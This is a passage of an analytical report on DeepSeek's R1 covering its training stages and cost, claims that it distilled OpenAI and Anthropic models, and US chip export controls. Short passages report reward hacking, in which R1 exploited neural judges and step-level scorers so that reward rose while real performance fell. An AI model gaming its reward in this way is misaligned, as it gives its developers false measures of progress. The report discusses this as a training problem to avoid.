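| AIME 2024: contest mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
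| Codeforces: competition programming (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider Polyglot: editing code | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0: preferred answers to general requests | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The first examples made the model easier to use but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, most of which the next stage restored. The finished R1 scores less than two points higher than R1-Zero in contest mathematics and four points lower in graduate-level science, but it is far better at editing code and answering ordinary requests. R1-Zero, which had learned only from checked answers, therefore already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability.

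DeepSeek used the neural judges only for the last 400 of stage 4's 1,700 updates, because longer use led to reward hacking. In one trial, the judge's scores kept rising while the model got worse at competition programming. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) offers a reason for the order of the stages: simple rules can safely build reasoning skills while they are fragile, and a developer can risk using learned judges once those skills are solid.

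Early users enjoyed R1's first-person, thinking-aloud style. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they chose it mainly for product reasons, that it reflected their own engineering and not human-like intelligence, and that it might lead users to trust the model too much. This supports the suspicion that some people overrated R1 because of how it wrote.

The choice of questions also helps explain R1's weakness on METR's long tasks. DeepSeek trained it mostly on self-contained problems whose answers a program could check, and R1 couldn't use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Guo and colleagues thought reinforcement learning for tool use would not be hard to set up and expected to fix the lack of tool use in the next version.

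### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek first published the cost of this training in the supplement to the Nature paper, again assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Step | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
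| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The GPU-hours in the table are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. The two main runs together took less than 12 days on a quarter as many chips as DeepSeek had used for V3.

The $294,000 covers only turning V3-Base into R1. A developer starting from nothing would also have to pay for pre-training, and DeepSeek's failure with smaller models suggests that a cheap base model would not have been enough. The published figures for V3 and R1 total $5.87 million, of which the reasoning stage is 5%. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* also treats the R1 figure as an addition to V3's cost. But other developers could avoid most of the bill because DeepSeek had put V3-Base online for anyone to download.

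Like V3's figure, the $294,000 leaves out most of the research. The table omits DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used older A100 chips, as well as the runs on other model sizes and two abandoned methods. If final runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of research computing, the range Denain and Wu found at three other companies, developing R1 took $1.3 million to $3.1 million of computing on top of V3. According to Second Thoughts, Zvi Mowshowitz had guessed in January 2025 that the true cost was in the low millions and possibly as much as $10 million.

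### Why the timing favoured a follower

That same January, Amodei had guessed, without seeing these numbers, that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap". He believed companies could match each other this quickly only while the method was new. At that stage, raising spending on reasoning training from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, and many companies could afford $1 million. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly because companies were already working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

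To express his argument, the earlier formula for a follower's budget needs one more term, the time *m* that the follower takes to learn the method. With *C* and *B* now covering only the reasoning stage,

*time to match = m + log(C / B) / log g*,

where the second term is zero if the follower can afford as much as the leader spends. At R1's prices it was zero for any serious developer, so the lag came down to how fast a company could learn. If a leader later spends $500 million on the reasoning stage and a follower can afford $100 million, the second term adds 14 months at Amodei's fourfold yearly rate. Nobody had measured *g* for so young a method, and a faster rate would shorten the delay.

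Part of R1's lag behind o1-preview came from waiting for a base model rather than from learning how to train reasoning. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model only 69 days after o1-preview, but it could hardly start the full-sized R1-Zero run until it had finished pre-training V3 in late 2024.

The published cost supports the first half of Amodei's argument. He also believed that o1 and R1 were trained at a similar scale, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train o1. If OpenAI spent far more, then DeepSeek matched it despite a large gap in spending, and Amodei's prediction that money would reopen the gap between leader and follower would look weaker.

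DeepSeek's researchers agreed with Amodei about scale, concluding from their experiments that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. But they stressed that the method needs a reliable way to check answers, and they ran into trouble with neural judges, which were not reliable enough. A company can spend hundreds of millions on this stage only if it has enough hard problems whose solutions it can verify. If those problems run short, extra chips would produce a smaller lead than Amodei expected. Measurements made since R1 can show whether the gap reopened.

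### How much DeepSeek owed to o1

The low cost of reasoning training raises a question posed by Second Thoughts: if adding reasoning to a language model was easy, why had only OpenAI done it, and if it was hard, how did DeepSeek do it in a few months? The usual answer is that discovering what works takes far more resources than repeating it. OpenAI had pursued the idea for years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in December 2024 that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works". In January 2025, a participant in a closed meeting of Chinese investors estimated that a follower needs a tenth of the computing power that the leader does.

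Dan Hendrycks made the strongest version of this claim. He argued that OpenAI's proof that the approach worked contributed most to its replication, because it led other companies to form teams to replicate it. He also thought that hints about dead ends had slowly leaked out through conversations at parties in San Francisco. His example of a dead end was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and had worked for board games. He estimated that replicating o1 took a few months once the idea was known.

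DeepSeek's account fits badly with that example, because its researchers tried two methods that a company with good inside information would probably have skipped. Early in R1's development, they tried tree search, splitting answers into parts and searching among them with a second network as a guide. Text offers vastly more possible continuations than a game of chess, and they couldn't train the guiding network well enough for the model to keep improving. They also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. That failed too, because steps were hard to define and check, and the model could easily exploit the judge scoring them.

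Other evidence also supports the view that R1-Zero was an independent discovery. DeepSeek already had GRPO from its earlier work, and Hendrycks himself pointed out that its 2024 papers show it was already pursuing reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI had announced that o1 learned by reinforcement learning but had not published the method, so DeepSeek had to decide for itself to skip the worked examples and reward only the answer and its format.

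The most direct evidence is an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's ordinary fine-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this model because it was too old to have learned from the output of o1 or any later reasoning model. V3-Base's web data, by contrast, contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

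The sentence that dates the experiment is ambiguous, though. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they conducted it "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model, OpenAI-o1". Taken literally, this means that they had the method working before September 2024. But they give the timing as a reason to think the base model had not seen any reasoning data, which requires only that the model itself predate o1. If that is all they meant, the experiment shows that the method works without o1's output, but not whether DeepSeek thought of it first. The result is also odd given the failure of DeepSeek's first 7-billion-parameter model. Alibaba's specialised training in mathematics may explain the difference.

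Second Thoughts guessed that DeepSeek began serious work on R1 only after OpenAI's announcement, but had no information on the date. The training time doesn't show when the work began, since 12 days fits easily into four months. Most likely, DeepSeek already had the algorithm and an interest in the problem, and o1 led it to commit its largest model and hundreds of chips. If so, OpenAI's announcement shortened the lag, but DeepSeek did not need OpenAI to teach it the method.

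### Replications

If timing favoured followers, other groups should have been able to repeat R1 as well. Kambhampati said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" with the Nature paper, so that others could verify and improve the algorithms. The paper's supplement lists three projects from 2025 that built on R1's approach, one each by Pan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Hugging Face. One researcher told Scientific American that R1 may have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. This is good evidence that the method spread quickly, but a project inspired by R1 may have been much smaller or may not have matched its results.

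Repeating the work exactly is harder. DeepSeek released the trained models, code for running them and samples of its data, but outsiders had to write their own training software and collect most of the questions. The published figures also don't quite match. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates used 32 questions each and went through the data 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but DeepSeek lists fewer than 90,000 reasoning questions. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on the Nature paper, calls for mandatory documentation of data and questions the paper's claims of innovation and cost-efficiency.

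The clearest published numbers for another base model come from DeepSeek, so they are not independent. Its researchers applied R1-Zero's method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 updates. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, close to the 50.0% of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size. The method therefore worked on a model that DeepSeek had not built, though the trained model fell well short of R1.

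They then fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning. This version scored 72.6%. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9% after the same fine-tuning, three times GPT-4o's score. For smaller models, imitating a stronger model's written reasoning worked much better than learning to reason by trial and error, and DeepSeek's researchers judged it more economical.

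## Distillation from US models

DeepSeek's researchers found that small models learned more from imitating R1 than from trial and error. Within days of R1's release, OpenAI raised the suspicion that R1 had learned from an American model in the same way. By November 2026 the accusation had spread to Chinese AI in general. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reported that an American official said the US government believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap.

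American companies have published some evidence that DeepSeek distilled their models, but the most specific evidence either concerns work after R1 or is undated. R1's published results suggest that copying OpenAI's models did little to improve its mathematics, though it could have helped more with other skills.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation needs a strong model, the teacher, and a weaker one, the student. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them and usually throws out answers that are wrong or badly laid out. It then trains the student to predict the remaining text one token at a time. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces

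*loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)*,

where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the student gave that token a probability of 25%, its loss on the token is 1.39. At 90% the loss is 0.11.

In the older academic form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model don't normally reveal all of these probabilities, so a rival has to train on the text the model produces.

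Press coverage in January 2025 also used "distillation" for a different practice. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*, which draws on Reuters, describes an established model grading a newer model's answers. The newer model can then be trained on the grades, without the established model's own answers. Good grades would have been valuable to DeepSeek, which could rely on its own neural reward models for only a few hundred updates before R1 learned to exploit them.

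People arguing about DeepSeek often conflate three ways that one model's text can end up in another's training data. One is by accident, when a developer crawls the web for pre-training text and collects chatbot answers that people have posted.

A developer can also deliberately question a rival's model and train on its answers. Reuters found an early example in a November 2024 paper, published two months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. The paper shows that Chinese researchers were training on o1's answers before R1 came out, though it doesn't implicate DeepSeek.

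The most informative material for distillation is a reasoning model's written reasoning. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which carries at most about ten bits. On a set of 2024 contest problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, and a student model can learn something from each token. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and showed users at most a summary, so anyone who collected o1's output in the ordinary way got its answers without the reasoning behind them.

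### What imitation of R1 achieved

DeepSeek compared two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained to imitate R1 and the other trained by reinforcement learning alone. The version that imitated R1 scored higher on every benchmark DeepSeek reported for both, which shows how much a student model can gain when its teacher's reasoning is available. The percentages below are for single attempts.

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning alone | Imitating R1 | R1 itself |
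|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: contest mathematics | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500: competition mathematics | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench: programming problems | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

On AIME, imitation closed 78% of the distance between the model trained by reinforcement learning and R1. On the science questions it closed 43%.

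Distillation gives a model more information per example than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning with groups of 16 attempts, the feedback shows only which attempts were right, at most 16 bits per question, and the model has to generate every attempt itself. If the run's 10,000 or more updates used batches as large as R1-Zero's, the Qwen model generated more than five million answers. The model distilled from R1 was trained on only 800,000 examples, but it could learn from each step of the reasoning in them.

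Results still depended on the starting model. DeepSeek also trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on R1's examples, and it scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly less than a Qwen model half its size. None of the six distilled models in *DeepSeek-R1* matched R1's single-attempt score on any of these benchmarks. But all six were far smaller than R1, and DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning would improve them substantially.

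These results are good evidence that other developers could catch up quickly by using R1, which DeepSeek's licence allows. They are often cited as a sign of what DeepSeek could have gained from OpenAI, but they are weaker evidence that DeepSeek could have caught up quickly by using o1. The student models were trained on R1's full reasoning, whereas o1's users did not see its full reasoning.

### Accusations about V3 and R1

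In January 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company knew of groups in China trying to replicate US models through distillation. OpenAI was reviewing whether DeepSeek had done so improperly. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, was investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in autumn 2024. The timing fits R1's development, but neither company published records that would let outsiders judge what DeepSeek had collected.

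Howard Lutnick, then President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing that he did not believe DeepSeek had acted "all above board", and he promised restrictions to keep the United States in the lead. David Sacks raised the same concern on television. Asia Financial quotes Naveen Rao of the US company Databricks, who called learning from rivals "par for the course" and compared it to carmakers buying and examining each other's engines. According to the article, Databricks does not distill models whose terms of service forbid it.

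In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that it was highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models. The committee relied on a statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models and used the models to grade answers. If OpenAI is right, hiding o1's reasoning did not fully protect it. But OpenAI is a competitor of DeepSeek, and the data behind its statement is not public.

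By April 2026, some people in Washington were treating the matter as settled. Yusuf Mahmood testified before the same committee that month that DeepSeek had carried out "the first highly publicized distillation attack" to create R1, and that it had described in a paper how it used external data to improve the model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes outside data, such as contest problems from public websites and questions from open datasets, but it attributes the reasoning examples to R1-Zero, with editing by V3 and human annotators. The paper therefore doesn't support the charge that R1 learned from an American model's reasoning.

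### DeepSeek's answer

In response to the accusation, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their Nature paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, Scientific American reports. They acknowledged that R1's base model, like most language models, was trained on whatever AI-written text was already on the web.

*DeepSeek-R1* says that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". It says the researchers did not intentionally add such text during the cooldown, the closing phase of pre-training, but it does not estimate how much there was. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* repeats this account and also quotes DeepSeek as saying that it licenses data from third-party providers, but outsiders can't inspect that data either.

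DeepSeek thus admits to accidentally collecting AI-generated text from the web, but denies copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. The denial, as Scientific American reports it, doesn't mention training on ordinary answers from those models or on grades they gave.

Two outside researchers found the reply credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked well enough without them. The replications don't establish whether DeepSeek used those examples, and DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper.

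R1's results at each training stage better indicate how much copying could have contributed. R1-Zero, which was given no worked examples, came within two points of the finished R1 on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. So even if an American model had secretly written every example used in the later stages, those examples could explain at most two points of R1's score on that contest.

Distillation could still have entered through V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero started from. DeepSeek finished pre-training it late in 2024, when OpenAI's only reasoning models were a few months old and OpenAI hid their reasoning, so most of the OpenAI text on the web must have come from earlier chat models. GPT-4o solved only 9.3% of the AIME problems. V3-Base could have learned from its answers how to set out a solution, but they contained few correct solutions to problems this hard.

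DeepSeek's control experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model older than o1, supports the same conclusion. On AIME 2025, a contest written after the base model's release, the version DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning scored 18.1%, against 4.6% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The experiment rules out help from o1's reasoning but not from older chatbots, whose text may also be in Alibaba's training data.

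R1 solved 75% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 80% for o1. A model that had only memorised o1's answers to old problems could not have scored that high.

All of this assumes that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero as it described. It also applies mainly to mathematics. R1 gained most of its ability to edit code and to answer general requests in the later stages, from fine-tuning examples and neural judges. A program can't easily check answers to general requests, so another company's model would be most useful there, as a source of examples or as a judge. If OpenAI's models did help DeepSeek, they probably helped with these skills.

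### Accusations about later models

OpenAI made a firmer accusation on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House Select Committee. It accused DeepSeek of extracting results from American models to train the next generation of R1, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI called this part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. In a passage quoted by The News, OpenAI says it knows that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) says the alleged copying continued throughout the previous year, while DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model.

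In a year, OpenAI went from reviewing whether DeepSeek had distilled its models to asserting that it had. But the quoted passages concern accounts and code, and don't give the amount of text DeepSeek obtained or identify a released model that was trained on it.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Moonshot and MiniMax are also Chinese developers, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the three companies' total. Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions, which it based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers.

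Some of the requests attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out step-by-step reasoning for finished answers. Others asked it to grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it could serve as the judge in reinforcement learning. These grading requests are consistent with the trouble DeepSeek had with its own neural judges. A third group asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

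A set of 150,000 exchanges couldn't replace pre-training, but that many good examples would be a substantial addition to fine-tuning data. If each exchange had been as long as R1's average reasoning on a contest problem, they would total about 1.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the text used to pre-train V3. For fine-tuning R1, DeepSeek used only a few thousand examples to start the first stage and 800,000 in the later one.

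Anthropic gives no dates for DeepSeek's campaign and names no model that resulted from it, so the numbers can't be tied to V3 or R1. The company also competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls. In the same post, it argued that people wrongly take Chinese laboratories' fast progress as evidence that the controls don't work, when much of that progress depends on American models. This conclusion deserves less weight than the post's detailed numbers because Anthropic offers no measurement to support it. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a years-old debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

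Chinese researchers have described some of this distillation in published work. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents and concluded that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to plan how AI agents should divide programming work.

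GPT-4o was 21 months old by then. Distilling a model that old is a cheap way to train another model on a particular task, but it transfers nothing from the newest American models. These papers are therefore good evidence that distillation is common in China, but not that it explains how Chinese companies stay close to the frontier.

### Washington and Beijing

In an April 2026 White House memo, according to ASIS International, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, named China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns. He warned that distilled products could appear to match the original models on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If he is right about the benchmarks, estimates based on them understate how far China trails the US.

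R1's strong scores on public mathematics tests and weaker results on METR's mostly private tasks partly fit this warning. But training R1 on self-contained problems could have produced the same pattern without distillation.

Reuters reported the rest of the government's campaign. In July 2026 Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. In September US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive distillation on an industrial scale. On 16 November, two days before a summit in Shenzhen that both presidents were due to attend, Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

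An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the Chinese side replied by defending distillation as a standard technique. According to the official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft but made no concrete commitments. China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that includes guidance encouraging distillation. The aim is to put small, cheap models into factories, and the documents contain no instructions to distill American models. Chinese developers were still unsure what was allowed. One person told Reuters that they had asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their output.

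Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed the American official's claim that distillation is the main cause of the narrowing gap. They told Reuters that it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer. For V3 and R1, the published record favours the two industry sources, because DeepSeek documented its engineering and reinforcement learning in enough detail for others to build on them.

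### Fast matching and dependence

A company that learns only from released models can't start before its rival releases one. Let *c* be the time it needs to collect the teacher's output and *τ* the time it needs to train on it. With *h*(CN) again the time a Chinese company holds a finished model before release,

*public lag ≥ c + τ + h*(CN).

Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's two main reasoning runs took less than 12 days of chip time. On these figures, a trailing lab with a strong base model could match a new reasoning model within weeks. R1's lag of 34 to 46 days behind the full o1 is therefore long enough for distillation to have played a part. However, DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview 15 days before the full o1, so it had a working reasoning model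 before it could have learned from that version.

How long the leader keeps a model to itself affects a distilling follower's laboratory lag but not its public lag. By the formula used earlier for release dates, the laboratory lag is at least *c + τ + h*(US), where *h*(US) is how long the American company holds the model before releasing it. A company that learned only from the released version of o3 would have been at least 117 days behind in the laboratory, even if it matched o3 the day after release.

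This gives the leader some control. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it protected its intellectual property partly by choosing carefully which frontier capabilities to include in released models. Hiding o1's reasoning was one such measure. But these measures also give customers less, and a company that withholds its best model earns nothing from selling it.

According to Tobin in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*, OpenAI had already tried to block all access from China in July 2024. Chinese programmers mostly turned to Meta's open models instead. If DeepSeek had depended heavily on OpenAI, the block should have slowed it down, yet China came unusually close to the American frontier the following winter. This is only weak evidence of independence, because the block was incomplete. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek's researchers used a November 2024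 version of GPT-4o to grade answers in safety tests. Grading test answers isn't training, but it shows that they could still get output from an OpenAI model.

Distillation explains how a model could match its teacher much better than how it could overtake it. A student that only imitates has no examples of anything its teacher can't do, and the models distilled from R1 all performed worse than R1. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Liang Wenfeng had made much the same complaint about Chinese companies in 2024.

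But a developer can go beyond imitation by using a teacher's examples to train a weak model until it solves some hard problems, then improving it further with reinforcement learning on checked answers. The teacher's ability doesn't limit that second step. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME, more than four times GPT-4o's score, after learning from an early R1. Whatever V3-Base had absorbed from OpenAI's chat models didn't limit DeepSeek to their level. A rival's model is more limiting when no program can check the answers and the developer relies on that model to judge them.

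Working out how many months distillation saved DeepSeek would take an experiment that only DeepSeek can run. It would train the same model twice, with and without the American text, and test both versions. If the scores differed by *Δ* points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the American frontier was rising by *r* points a month, then

*months saved = Δ / r*.

If R1 had scored three points lower on the index without the text from US models, the text would have saved DeepSeek 3.6 months at the rate the index rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (about 0.8 points a month), but 1.4 months at the rate between o1-mini and o1 (about 2.1 points a month). Even a perfect experiment would leave some doubt about the number of months, because it depends on which models are used to set the rate.

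OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing dated records of what DeepSeek-linked accounts requested between September 2024 and January 2025. Another developer could estimate the effect of AI-generated text collected accidentally from the web by pre-training one model on pages from before ChatGPT and another on recent pages, though the recent pages would differ in other ways too. Anthropic's post does not estimate the time saved, and Reuters reports no figure to support the American official's claim.

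## Chips, export controls and what the releases say about them

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to stay just inside a US export limit. By the time V3 came out, selling H800s to China without a licence had been illegal for more than a year. Some people concluded from the two models that export controls had failed, and others that the controls had come too late to affect the models. Choosing between these readings requires knowing when DeepSeek got its chips, how many it had and whether it later ran short.

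### What a Chinese company could buy, and when

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to a chip only if it was both fast and well connected. The Commerce Department scored speed as

*score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number*.

Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the usual training chip of the time, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives it a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 scores about 15,800.

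Nvidia responded to the export rule with the H800, which computes as fast as the H100 but needed no licence because its links carry only 400 gigabytes a second. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he and others had noticed quite early that developers could work around the slower links in training. V3 supports his claim. The slower links connect chips within a server, while much of DeepSeek's engineering went into traffic between servers, which the rule did not restrict.

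In October 2023 the department dropped the test for link speed, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also added lower thresholds for chips with a lot of computing power for their size. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 2,368 and has 15% of the H100's computing speed. But it has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster. Patel and colleagues say this has made the H20 efficient for DeepSeek to run finished models on.

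| Period | US rule | Nvidia AI chips a Chinese company could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 2022 | No general limit | A100 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Limit on speed and links together | H800, and a similar version of the A100 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | Limit on speed alone | H20 |
| April to July 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | None of the above without a licence |
| From July 2025 | Government promises H20 licences | H20, with a licence |
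| From January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H20 and H200, with a licence |

The last two changes loosened the rules. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. It was better than any chip China could have bought legally in the previous three years. When shipments of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes all the H chips, stopped in late 2026, some Chinese companies were planning to run models on H200s, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*.

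Chinese developers could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The policy analyst Paul Triolo told Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that data centres in places such as Southeast Asia could legally buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to Chinese companies. The rule the White House was defending eight days before R1's release would have limited this, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. The Commerce Department first restricted remote access in November 2026. At the same time, it began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

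### What DeepSeek held

High-Flyer's purchase of 10,000 A100s was legal, since Patel and colleagues date it to 2021, before US export controls covered the chip. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) repeats an estimate that at most five Chinese companies had more than 10,000 graphics processors, and High-Flyer was the only one that wasn't a large technology firm. The engineers who built its A100 cluster used a cheaper version of the chip that plugs into an ordinary server slot. In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), they report 80% of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 system for less than 60% of the power and about half the construction cost.

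Those chips alone might have been enough to train V3. By DeepSeek's own count of FLOP per token, pre-training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At a third of their 16-bit peak, 10,000 A100s would finish that in about 41 days. That speed is optimistic, because the A100 doesn't support the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic used to train V3, and a mixture of experts would strain the cluster's slower links. Even at half that speed, the run would take less than three months. A company that had bought no chips since 2021 would therefore probably have had enough computing power to train V3, regardless of any limits on later sales.

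The H800s were probably legal too. Amodei presumed that Nvidia's customers had shipped them to China between the 2022 and 2023 export rules. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported were only the cluster that trained V3. Patel and colleagues believed the company had access to about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and an unstated number of H20s, for a total of around 50,000 Hopper chips. They provided no inventory or purchase records to support the estimate. Amodei relied on it but stressed that DeepSeek had not confirmed any of it.

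Others claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said so on television in January 2025, but he described it as his understanding and offered no documents. Patel and colleagues rejected the claim, which may have started as a garbled version of their estimate. ChinaTalk had already reported Dylan Patel's guess of "50k Hopper GPUs" in its introduction to Liang's 2024 interview, and the H100 is the best-known Hopper chip.

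The difference is large. If the 30,000 chips that Patel and colleagues don't itemise were all H20s, the fleet had the computing speed of

*10,000 + 10,000 + 0.15 × 30,000 = 24,500*

H100s, about half of what the claim implies.

Liang later gave his own figure at a meeting with investors in May 2026, according to minutes that leaked that July. He put DeepSeek's stock at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-generation chips and said the company buys all it can find at a reasonable price, according to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, but an institution that invested in the company vouched for them to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*).

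| Account | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V3's technical report, December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek's description of one training cluster |
| *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, August 2024 | 10,000 A100s | Its builders' description of the machine |
| Patel and colleagues, January 2025 | About 50,000 Hopper chips of three types | An outside firm's analysis of the chip market |
| Alexandr Wang, January 2025 | About 50,000 H100s | His stated understanding |
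| Liang, May 2026, in OKdiario | Equivalent of about 20,000 H-generation chips | Leaked minutes |

Liang's figure is close to the 24,500 calculated from the January 2025 estimate. If both are roughly right, DeepSeek's computing power hardly grew in the 16 months after R1. But Liang was raising money to buy more chips, which gave him a reason to make the stock sound small, and he may have left out rented chips or any he couldn't admit to owning.

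### Smuggled chips

Nvidia could not legally sell H100s to China without a licence, so the 10,000 in Patel and colleagues' estimate would be hard to explain innocently. Amodei said someone must have smuggled them or bought them through a shell company in a third country. He inferred this from the estimate and had no separate evidence that the chips existed.

*DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that US officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4, released on 24 April 2026, on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and the US bars exports of Blackwell chips to China. McGuire finds it notable that V4's technical report, unlike V3's, doesn't name the training chips. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly said DeepSeek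 and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwells.

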